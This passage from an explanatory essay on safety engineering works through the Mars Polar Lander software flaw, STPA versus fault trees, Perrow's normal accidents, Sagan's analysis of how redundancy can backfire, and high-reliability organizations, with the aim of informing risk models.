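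Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row from any one leg as a landing.

About a minute before landing, the legs unfolded. In tests, this movement usually made a sensor give a false touchdown signal, which lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always span two readings, one shorter than 10 never would, and one in between might, depending on timing. The JPL Special Review Board reports two tests on a lander built for a 2001 mission, at temperatures like those on Mars. In each, at least one leg produced a signal long enough to have stopped the engines.

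The systems engineers had foreseen false readings. They required that the software not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height they later raised to 40 metres. They also required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other programmes. The software's own specification included the early start but omitted the ban on using early data.

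The software therefore stored any touchdown signal it received when the legs unfolded, and no instruction cleared it. At 40 metres the software checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that were signalling touchdown at that moment. The legs had stopped shaking long before, so every sensor passed. The software was set to stop the engines if it had a working sensor and a stored touchdown signal once it was allowed to act on that signal, and all these conditions were now met. The lander would have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 80 kilometres an hour.

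In STAMP's terms, the safety constraint was that the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground, and the unsafe command was a mid-air shutdown. The software issued that command because a stored value wrongly recorded that a leg had touched down. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, analyses a lander crash of this kind as a control loop and traces the false value to misleading feedback caused by leg vibration. Corrective feedback was also missing, because the sensors' later, accurate "no touchdown" readings could not change the stored value. The engineers of the 2001 lander added one line of code that reset the value before each check.

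Whether a part failed here depends on which specification is used. The sensors behaved as they usually did when the legs unfolded. The software met its own written requirements but violated the system requirement they were derived from. For modelling safety effort, it matters more which kinds of spending could have caught the flaw.

More testing of the Mars Polar Lander's software against its specification would not have caught the problem, because the specification lacked the relevant requirement. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans at any level called for a check that brief false signals would do no harm.

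A test of the whole system had a better chance of finding the flaw. On 4 June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running. An error in a wiring drawing had left the sensors miswired, so no signal reached the software. The technicians found the mistake, rewired the sensors and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked. They didn't unfold the legs again, though the board thinks that doing so might have exposed the flaw.

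Feedback between people was also missing. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had already shown the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who the board thinks would probably have known about the signals. The flaw was discovered only after the mission was lost, when an engineer testing the 2001 lander was too early in pressing a button that simulated touchdown. He let go at once and was surprised that the engines still shut down early.

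All this makes early shutdown the most probable cause of the loss, but nobody has proved it, because the project had saved money by leaving out the equipment that would have sent data during the descent. The JPL board had "little doubt" about its explanation but could not rule out others. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), a separate panel that reviewed NASA's recent Mars missions, noted that the lander may never have reached the stage at which its engines fired. The panel concluded that if it did, early shutdown almost certainly destroyed it. Other possibilities included a landing site too rough to survive and a parachute that came down on top of the lander.

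The tests do show that the lander carried a fatal flaw that component testing had missed, whatever destroyed it. (Leveson's slides say that the false signals came when the parachute opened, but the board's tests and the later handbook put them at the unfolding of the legs.)

### Whether early design makes safety cheap

In Leveson's view, safety costs less when engineers design it in from the start, because design decisions build on one another. While a system exists only on paper, its designers can remove a hazard by changing a requirement. Later, they also have to redo the decisions that depend on the hazardous one.

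STPA suits this argument because it needs only a sketch of who controls what, which analysts can draw before anyone has chosen the parts. Written records matter too. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's textbook, explains that checking whether a late change is safe is usually "enormously expensive", if possible at all, because engineers often have to redo analyses that nobody recorded or that they can't find. *Safety-III*, Leveson's critique of a rival approach to safety, adds that preventing accidents usually raises productivity, because accidents are costly and operators who don't have to fear causing a tragedy can concentrate on efficiency.

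Her evidence for the difference in cost is weaker than her argument for it. Her slides include a curve in which the cost of a fix rises from the concept stage to operation, but the vertical axis runs from "low" to "high" without units, and the slides cite no data for the curve. Otherwise she relies on cases such as the retired Atlas F missiles.

The missile-defence analysis is more informative because it comes with figures. Two people did it in five months and found so many ways to launch by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In a race model, where safety effort includes lost speed, that delay would count for far more than the two salaries. Doing the analysis at the concept stage would probably have avoided much of the delay, though nobody can verify this.

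Mars Polar Lander complicates the rule. The fix would have taken one line of code and been cheap at almost any time before the landing. But nobody found the flaw in time, so early analysis would have helped mainly by giving engineers more chances to notice it. The cost of a late fix depends on what has to change, and a missile silo is much harder to change than a program.

Testing the general claim also requires counting the early analyses that found nothing or that later design changes made useless. Suppose an early analysis costs $1 million and a late repair costs $10 million more than an early one. The analysis pays for itself if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of catching such a flaw. Leveson's cases show that late repairs can be very expensive, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that an analysis catches a flaw, because she chose them for having flaws. A modeller can reasonably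 assume that early effort improves safety more than the same effort made late, but has no measured ratio to put into a formula.

### Comparing it with fault trees

The older methods work differently. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers go through the parts one at a time and ask what would happen if each failed. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. If they know the probability of each event, they can calculate the probability of the accident.

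Suppose, using made-up figures, that a battery fills a compartment with smoke on one flight in 100,000 and that the smoke-removal fans fail on one flight in 10,000. If the two events are independent, both happen on one flight in a billion. But if a faulty battery also cuts power to the fans, both happen on one flight in 100,000, ten thousand times as often. Leveson and Thomas describe such a dependence on the Boeing 787, whose ventilation lost power because of the battery fault that produced the smoke. The battery's manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A fault tree can include such a dependence, but only if the analyst has noticed it.

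The two approaches also produce different results. Leveson's slides compare an aviation industry standard for aircraft brakes with an STPA analysis. The standard's worked example requires that a plane lose all wheel braking on fewer than five flights in 10 million. The STPA analysis describes how automatic brakes might brake too little on a wet runway. Skidding wheels send confusing speed signals, the brake controller registers that the plane has already slowed down, and it stops braking. The suggested remedy is to measure the plane's deceleration in more than one way. A designer can use that remedy directly, while a regulator with a limit to enforce may prefer the standard's number.

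Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or had no failed part. In some cases the analysts didn't know that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. Leveson and Thomas also say that STPA took much less time and money, and in her slides Leveson describes the saving as "orders of magnitude".

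They give no counts of scenarios or hours for these comparisons, and refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on the method. The claims come from the people who developed and teach the method. A longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily better, since a hundred far-fetched scenarios may add less risk than one worn valve. A convincing test would give separate teams the same system and number of hours, and have outsiders judge the results against accidents the teams hadn't heard about.

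Fault trees did better on Mars Polar Lander than Leveson's account would suggest. After NASA lost the lander's sister spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior engineers to look for ways the landing might fail. Their fault tree included early engine shutdown caused by the touchdown sensors. This led them to ask about the software, but they accepted a wrong description of it from Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which had built the lander. An STPA analyst would have asked the same question and might have received the same answer.

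After the loss, a fault tree revealed a second flaw in the lander's software. If the main radio receiver had failed during the descent, a logic error would have kept the software from switching to the backup. Careful code reviews had missed this error, and the board recommended fault trees for planning future software tests. So the older methods can find design flaws when the people using them look beyond broken parts.

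### Objections to the method

STPA takes a lot of work because analysts have to examine every command from every controller in four ways and then search for the causes of each unsafe one. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Leveson replies that the older methods take even longer, and she can point to the ten person-months spent analysing missile defence. That is little labour for a weapon system, though she gives no figure for a fault tree of the same system.

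Another objection is that nobody can show that an analysis is complete. The four kinds of unsafe control cover the ways a given command can go wrong, but the analysts still have to think of all the controllers, commands and causes. Leveson and Thomas overstate their case when they write that including software and operators ensures that the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses". Leveson is more modest in *Safety-III*, where she writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent everything. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps. This should reduce omissions, but it can't prove there are none. Fault trees have the same weakness, which can be hard to see because the probability at the top of the tree looks just as precise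 when the analyst has left something out.

For a modeller, the most important objection to STPA is that it produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this on principle, because calculating a failure rate requires assuming that failures happen at random, with a stable pattern that testing can reveal. Metal fatigue and worn bearings fit that assumption well enough. Software doesn't wear out, and a program with a flaw like the lander's will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same signals. Human errors aren't random in this sense either, because they depend on the situation in which people work.

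This is a good argument against treating a design flaw like a worn bearing, but it doesn't rule out probabilities altogether. Before the lander's descent, an engineer who knew how the project had tested its software could have put the chance of a fatal flaw at, say, 10%. Such a figure expresses uncertainty about whether the flaw exists, and it can't be measured on a test bench. Insurers and investors rely on judgements like this, and so does anyone who puts a number on the risk from advanced AI. The weakness of these judgements is that different people will choose very different figures.

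Some users of STPA want at least a ranking of its results. The Finnish research centre VTT's guide to the method includes an extension for prioritizing them. A ranking helps a project team decide what to fix first, but a modeller can't use it as a probability, because it doesn't show how much more dangerous the first item is than the second.

### Using the results in a risk function

Suppose that failing parts cause a disaster with a probability of 8%, and unsafe interactions between working parts cause one with a probability of 4%. If these are the only sources of risk and they are independent, the total risk is 11.7%. Suppose also that each doubling of the budget for better parts halves the risk from failing parts but doesn't change the risk from interactions. The first doubling lowers the total to 7.8%.

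A modeller who sees only the budget and the total risk would conclude that each doubling of the budget cuts the risk by about a third, and would predict a risk of 3.5% after three doublings and 1.1% after six. The true figures are 5% and 4.1%, because the total cannot fall below the 4% that comes from interactions. The modeller's formula fits the early data well, and the error appears only at the large budgets that a policy might recommend.

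STPA can show that the second source exists and which design changes would shrink it. It can't show whether the source contributes 4% or 0.04%, and at 0.04% the modeller's formula would be much more accurate. It makes sense to run the model with a range of values for the second source to see whether the missing probability affects its conclusions.

A single realistic accident scenario that extra compute doesn't affect, however unlikely, is enough to disprove Jensen and colleagues' result that a subsidy can bring safety arbitrarily close to 100%. Jones's formula is more robust because it includes a term, φ, for the share of the risk that spending can remove, and accidents that spending doesn't affect fall outside that share.

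Jones's conclusion still depends on φ, the share of the risk that spending can reach. If that share were a tenth instead of half, the product in his rough rule would fall from 3 to about 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. STPA could show that φ is below 1, but the choice between a large budget and none depends on whether φ is above or below about 0.17.

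## Checking whether added safeguards add risk

Most of the models above assume that, at a given level of capability, a developer can't raise its risk by taking more precautions. Fermi 1, a nuclear reactor in Michigan, is a counterexample. Its designers worried that if the core melted, the fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* says they added conical metal guides to spread out the molten fuel, with a thin zirconium liner on top.

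On 5 October 1966, radiation alarms went off while the reactor was running at about 30% power. A piece of the liner had broken off, and Touran (2022), a nuclear engineer, records that it blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, the liner hadn't been needed to deal with a meltdown.

One reactor isn't enough to tell how often added safeguards add risk. Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan have each given reasons to expect this in some kinds of systems but not others.

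### What happened at Three Mile Island

According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate the one at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let the pressure out, and the reactor shut itself down, both as designed. Backup pumps started, but valves on their lines were closed and no water got through. When the pressure fell, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water drained away from fuel that was still producing heat.

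A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Emergency pumps began to inject water, but pockets of steam had pushed up the water level that the operators were watching. The system looked too full, so they cut back the injection, as they had been trained to do. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what was wrong. Closing a second valve on the same line stopped the loss of water, according to a National Academies volume. By then, much of the core had overheated, and more than half of it melted.

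Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes an accident that involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators' trained response made things worse. The designers hadn't imagined that steam could mislead the operators in this way.

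After the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry improved its training and equipment and modified the plant design. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow considered these steps useful but minor, because he thought the problem was the kind of system a nuclear plant is.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow calls an accident like this a *system accident*. Two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that nobody who designed or ran the system could have anticipated. He distinguishes it from a *component failure accident*, in which a part breaks and the damage spreads along a path that people understand. (Some of Leveson's examples, such as the live missile, go further than Perrow's, because no part fails at all.)

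Perrow lists signs of the two properties that make system accidents possible. The signs of interactive complexity are parts that are close together or depend on a shared component, feedback loops, multiple controls that affect each other, and operators having to infer the system's state from indirect readings. For example, chemical plants often use waste heat from one step to warm another, so trouble can appear in an unexpected place. An assembly line is *linear* because a breakdown in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

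A system is tightly coupled when its process can't be delayed, its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and only one method will work. Any spare capacity has to be built in from the start. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. A university has many complex interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or retract a mistaken decision.

Combining the two properties gives a chart with four cells. These are some of Perrow's placements:

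| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, government agencies with several goals |

Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Designs, equipment, procedures and people all fail sometimes. Engineers respond with alarms, backups and other safeguards, which can fail too. A complex system has so many possible combinations of failures that nobody can prepare for all of them, and some will defeat the safeguards. Loose coupling gives people time to work out what is happening, but in a tightly coupled system the failures spread before they can.

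An "inevitable" accident can still have a low probability. If a nuclear plant had, say, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a system accident each year, one plant running for 40 years would have about a 2% chance of ever having one, while 400 such plants would have one every five years on average. A race model usually covers a single system that somebody builds once. Perrow's argument would set a minimum risk in such a model, but he doesn't say how high that minimum is.

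Systems can also move within the chart. Perrow points out that jet engines are less complex than the piston engines they replaced, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once new rules kept aircraft apart in narrow lanes. He suggests scaling down dangerous systems that people don't abandon, or redesigning them to be more linear and less tightly coupled. This weakens the complaint by Dulac and colleagues that he considered no remedy except redundancy. They have more reason to call his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" in *Beyond Normal Accidents*, because if redesign works, accidents are inevitable only for as long as the design stays the same.

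### Who should be in control

Perrow also thinks that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need two incompatible kinds of organization. They need centralized control because events move fast, the right response is fixed in advance, and only people at the top can see the whole system. But their complexity also makes decentralized control necessary, because only the operators closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures.

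Three Mile Island shows the danger of the centralized approach. The operators reduced the water supply because they followed a rule that others had written for a different situation. Letting operators ignore rules whenever the readings looked odd would create a different danger, since the rule is usually right and there may be no time to debate it. Perrow found that risky systems tended to err towards centralization, which suited the managers and designers who made the choice. He saw no clear solution except a massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

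A safety budget can pay for stricter procedures or for operators with the training and authority to depart from them. Spending more on both doesn't settle whether operators should follow the procedures in an emergency. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with few accidents, are more hopeful than Perrow. But Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons, and he sided with Perrow.

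### How backups can backfire

The simplest argument for redundancy is that the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor on a car whose brake circuits each fail with probability 1 in 10. With two circuits, the chance of having no brakes is 1 in 100, and with three it is 1 in 1,000. A shared cause of failure, as with the Boeing 787's battery and fans, would make this calculation wrong. If a tenth of each circuit's failures come from contaminated fluid that disables them all, the chance of having no brakes can't fall below 1 in 100, however many circuits the car has.

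In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) described three ways in which extra protection can increase danger, not just stop reducing it. He was writing after the attacks of September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites.

One is that a backup can cause a failure that destroys everything else, which engineers call a *common-mode error*. Sagan's example is the number of engines on a jumbo jet. He assumes that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also disable the other engines. Suppose that each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, which is absurdly high but makes the sums easy, and that the plane can fly on one engine:

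- With one engine, the plane crashes on 10% of flights.
- With two engines, there is a 7.8% chance that at least one fails destructively and a 0.4% chance that both fail quietly. The total is 8.2%.
- With three engines, the chance of a destructive failure rises to 11.5%, and all three almost never fail quietly together. The plane is now less safe than it was with one engine.

More reliable engines strengthen the case for having fewer of them. If an engine fails on only one flight in 10,000, two engines will almost never both fail on the same flight without either failure being destructive. A third engine then improves safety only if fewer than about one failure in 10,000 is destructive. Sagan reports that Boeing chose two engines for its 777 after a similar analysis, because modern engines were so reliable that a third or fourth would have added more risk than it removed.

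Connections between a system and its backup can be harder to see. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a blog post that borrows Sagan's title, retells a story from his book on nuclear weapons accidents. The United States relied on a radar base at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. If the base went silent, commanders needed to know whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications link had broken, so they kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the United States would have lost both sources of information at once and might have responded to an attack that hadn't happened.

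People who know they have a backup can also make less effort, which Sagan calls *social shirking*. In Sagan's model, one guard working alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards succeed 84% of the time, four succeed 76% of the time, and six always fail.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) changes the assumption that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumes a reduction of 15% of its current value, so protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, protection climbs to nearly 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. Bunn thinks his version is more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently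 don't believe that six guards provide no protection.

Extra guards could even make each guard more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. It could also have two people present at every critical task, so that one traitor couldn't act alone. But plants that expand in a hurry may overwork their guards, check new recruits less carefully and hold down pay. Bunn reports some evidence of all three after 2001. He found no public data on how protection changes with the number of guards, and suggested collecting it from the mock attacks that plants already have to stage.

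The same uncertainty affects an example that the design researcher Donald Norman added in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed, apparently because its switches were upside down. Norman suspects that each reviewer relied on the others. But the reviewers may have missed the error because they all worked from the same documents, in which case a smaller group would have missed it too.

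In Sagan's remaining mechanism, *overcompensation*, people take more risks because they feel protected. He cites research finding that child poisonings rose after laws required childproof caps on aspirin bottles, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He also applies the mechanism to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, worried that the cold would slow the first O-ring. Four senior managers there wanted to postpone, but they reversed their decision after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring, which the cold disabled along with the first.

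Others blame pressure to launch on schedule, or a culture that had gradually come to accept warning signs. Sagan's explanation does fit what the managers said afterwards. One of them recalled concluding that the second seal would hold. But the shuttle would not necessarily have been safer with one seal, since NASA might never have flown it that way, or might have launched that morning anyway.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms for a guard force. Security rose with recruitment at first, then fell because of infiltrators. Shirking wasted effort and worsened that decline, while overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains. The decline depended on the assumption that the organization's capacity to vet and supervise guards stays fixed as the force grows. A simulation can't show whether real organizations behave this way, but this one gives a reason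 to check whether vetting and supervision grow with staffing. A developer that doubles its safety reviewers without adding supervisors is closer to Sagan's case than one that expands both.

### A worked example

The following illustration puts the benefit and the danger of a safeguard into one risk function. Suppose that each safeguard fails with probability 0.1 when a system needs it, and that an accident happens if every safeguard fails. Each one also brings its own 0.001 chance of causing the accident, as the liner at Fermi did. With k safeguards, the risk is roughly

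risk = 0.1^k + 0.001k.

| Safeguards | All of them fail | One of them causes the accident | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.50% |

The second safeguard removes almost 90% of the risk. The third removes two thirds of the remaining risk, but the fourth makes the system very slightly more dangerous.

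The turning point depends on the side risk, which is the hardest number to measure. If each safeguard has a 0.01 chance of causing the accident, two are best, and if the chance is 0.0001, four are best. If engineers halved the original side risk, perhaps by making each safeguard simpler, three safeguards would bring the total risk down to 0.25%. No number of the original safeguards can achieve that, so money would be better spent here on design than on a fourth safeguard.

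A defender of spending-based models can answer that nobody has to buy the fourth safeguard. A developer with a larger budget can stop at three and spend the rest on something useful or save it, so the lowest risk that a budget *can* buy never rises as the budget grows. This argument is correct if the developer knows when another safeguard would add risk. Sagan would reply that this is often hard to know in complex organizations, because nobody can estimate the probabilities of very rare events well. Developers may also have other reasons to keep adding safeguards. After a disaster, officials need to show the public that they are doing something, and a new safeguard is easier to point to than a simpler design. A risk function that always falls therefore describes what a well-informed developer could achieve, and may understate the risk from what real developers will do.

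### Testing the theory

Perrow's theory predicts where the turning point should matter most, so we need to know how well the theory holds up. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to show which accidents it covers, and that parts of it appear to be wrong. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), he argued that a rival approach, which blames management failures, explains even Three Mile Island, Perrow's founding case.

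Perrow's account gives Hopkins some support. Three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before, so a company that learned from its mistakes might have prevented them. Perrow also writes that people at every level of the company didn't appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He argues that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had. One accident at a plant where people weren't trying hard can't confirm that. Confirming it would require finding a well-run plant of the same type that had a similar accident, and counting the well-run plants that didn't.

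Perrow accepts that system accidents are rare and that component failure accidents are far more common. He writes that the Challenger disaster, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Bhopal gas leak were all avoidable and not truly system accidents. So a modeller who uses the chart to predict disasters can't assume that most of the risk in the top right cell comes from the interactions that define it.

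He does use Bhopal, where a chemical leak killed thousands, to argue that a lack of disasters proves little. The US government calculated that the country had 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. None led to a comparable disaster, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. The argument is sound, but it is about luck after a release and applies equally to simple systems.

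Safeguards can also cause accidents outside Perrow's category. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown, which he attributes to large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. A modeller who rejects the chart may therefore still need a term for the risk that safeguards add.

Sagan later tried to strengthen the theory by adding the limits of human reasoning and the interests of competing groups, such as managers whose careers depend on production. Hopkins objected that such changes replace the theory instead of extending it. That seems right at least for group interests, which can make any organization careless, whatever its position in the chart.

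The best support would come from measurements. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker found a way to measure complexity and coupling in chemical plants, and that their 1999 study "supports and even extends" his theory. But he gives no figures, and he is judging support for his own theory. A study of one industry also can't show that the chart ranks nuclear plants, airlines and universities correctly. A fair test would have to account for size, because a complex plant usually has more pipes and valves that can leak.

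### Placing a system in the chart

Perrow's lists of signs have no units or cut-off points, so two careful analysts could put the same system in different cells. A modeller can reduce the disagreement by recording things that others can check:

- how many safeguards depend on the same power supply, software, data or staff;
- which facts about the system's state operators can observe directly, and which they have to infer, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the relief valve;
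- how long the operators can pause the process without causing damage, compared with how long they usually take to diagnose a fault;
- whether they have another way to finish the job if the usual one fails, and whether anybody has tried it;
- how many past incidents involved a combination of failures that no earlier analysis had listed.

Checking whether a safeguard contributed to an accident requires a comparison group. Perrow complains that investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident rarely look at plants that had the same conditions and no accident. If nine out of ten similar plants also have safeguards that share a power supply, and have run for decades without trouble, the shared supply isn't enough to explain the accident.

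Incident logs can also help modellers estimate the side risk. Suppose a plant recorded 60 incidents last year and safeguards started 12 of them, or a fifth, for example through false alarms that shut down working pumps. The modeller would still have to judge how many of the 12 could have become disasters, but could reject a risk function that sets the side risk at zero.

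## Checking what the organization contributes

If two companies run identical plants with the same safeguards and safety budget, but one company's staff test the backup pumps every week while the other's sign the test forms without doing the tests, their risks differ. A spending-based model would still give both companies the same risk, and Perrow's chart would put them in the same cell.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called *high-reliability organizations*, which seemed unusually good at keeping a hazardous technology safe. If the researchers could find out what these organizations did differently, others could copy it, and risk modellers would know which differences between companies to include.

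### On the flight deck

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts led the early work, which covered two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, the management of an electricity grid and fire-fighting teams. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes the carriers as the most extreme case, because flight operations at sea had the least stable environment and the greatest tension between safety and efficiency of anything the group studied.

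On paper, an aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy and clear chains of command. Rochlin and colleagues expected constant formal orders and salutes, but when they watched the daily work and talked to the crew, they found the ship surprisingly flexible. They also concluded that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely and on schedule. The crew divided the work among small groups and depended on the connections between them.

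Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear (the cables that stop a landing aircraft), and the officer in charge of flight operations watched over them. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices that researchers drew from such cases, including duplicated channels for decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, a strong safety culture, continuous training, learning from near misses, and simulations of possible failures.

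Later work moved from these arrangements to habits of mind. In a 1999 paper, Karl Weick, an organizational theorist at the University of Michigan, with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, named five habits of people in reliable organizations. They are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, attentive to what is happening on the front line, committed to recovering from surprises, and willing to let whoever has the expertise make decisions. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* explains that the 1999 paper described what people do from moment to moment, which the Berkeley work had not done.

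Weick also applied these ideas to forest fires. In *South Canyon Revisited*, about the July 1994 fire that killed fourteen people, he described preventing such disasters as "an ongoing struggle for alertness." If he is right, a company can't buy alertness once and keep it, the way it can a thicker wall.

### What the carriers had to spare

Assigning three people to one setting on a carrier means paying three people, so the carriers don't show that good organization is a cheap substitute for spending. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the Berkeley group observed the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft and cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision, and that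 spacing takes up airspace that could hold more flights.

These organizations had a lot of *margin*, the spare money, time, weight or performance that absorbs what goes wrong. People who recommend their practices often leave this out. A company on a tight schedule can adopt the briefings and the vocabulary fairly easily, but it can't freely cancel a day's work. The studies are consistent with the view that reliability needs both margin and good organization, but they can't separate the effects of the two because they include no organization that followed the same practices without the margin.

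### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Sagan compared two theories of accidents in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. High-reliability theory holds that well-designed and well-managed organizations can prevent serious accidents. Normal accident theory, Perrow's argument, holds that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are rare but inevitable. Sagan asked which theory better explained the record of American nuclear weapons. The commands that controlled them had disciplined, intensively trained staff and strong reasons to avoid a disaster, so if high-reliability theory was right, it should have held there.

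Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one of his cases, from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. An Atlas missile there was ready for a test launch when American forces went on higher alert at the start of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The Air Force went ahead with the test a few days later, although Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. The danger came from carrying out a routine plan at the wrong time, not from an equipment failure.

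Another case is the bomber that crashed near the Thule radar base in 1968 with four nuclear bombs aboard. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the next day the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air. A believer in high reliability can point out how quickly the organization learned. But a sceptic can answer that the practice had continued through numerous earlier accidents, including crashes and bombs dropped by mistake.

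Sagan sided with the sceptics and concluded that organizations have inherent limits on how safe they can be. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the book on why he expected trouble with nuclear weapons in particular. Political leaders wanted the weapons to be always ready, under any circumstances, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one demand tend to work against the other. High-reliability theory assumes that leaders agree on putting safety first, but these leaders also demanded constant readiness.

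The near misses Sagan collected don't settle the matter as firmly as his verdict suggests. Leveson and colleagues admire the collection but note that a reader can take it as evidence of good luck or of defences that worked. The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't settle it either, because sixty years without one is consistent with both a very safe organization and a fairly dangerous one. Even if the chance of an explosion had been 1 in 50 every year, there would have been about a 30% chance of getting through sixty years without one.

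The commands Sagan studied came close to disaster despite their discipline, training and ample funding, so modellers shouldn't use a risk function in which an excellent organization reduces the remaining risk to zero.

### Leveson's objections to high-reliability practice

Leveson and colleagues object that the Berkeley researchers chose organizations for their good records and then credited those records to the practices they found there. *Organizing for Reliability* illustrates the problem with a story about a gun drill in which one soldier carried out a step that nobody could explain to the inspecting officer. A First World War veteran later recognized the step as holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. A researcher listing the habits of a successful gun crew would have included that step. To identify the useful habits, the researcher would also need to study crews with bad records.

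They also think the organizations had unusual advantages. La Porte and Consolini described people who knew almost everything technical about their work and used stable processes. Aircraft carriers had changed in only a few major ways in nearly 75 years, and air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30. Safety was also nearly the whole purpose of a peacetime landing exercise or of air traffic control. A chemical company, by contrast, also has to make chemicals, and a company competing on new technology can't wait decades to understand it fully.

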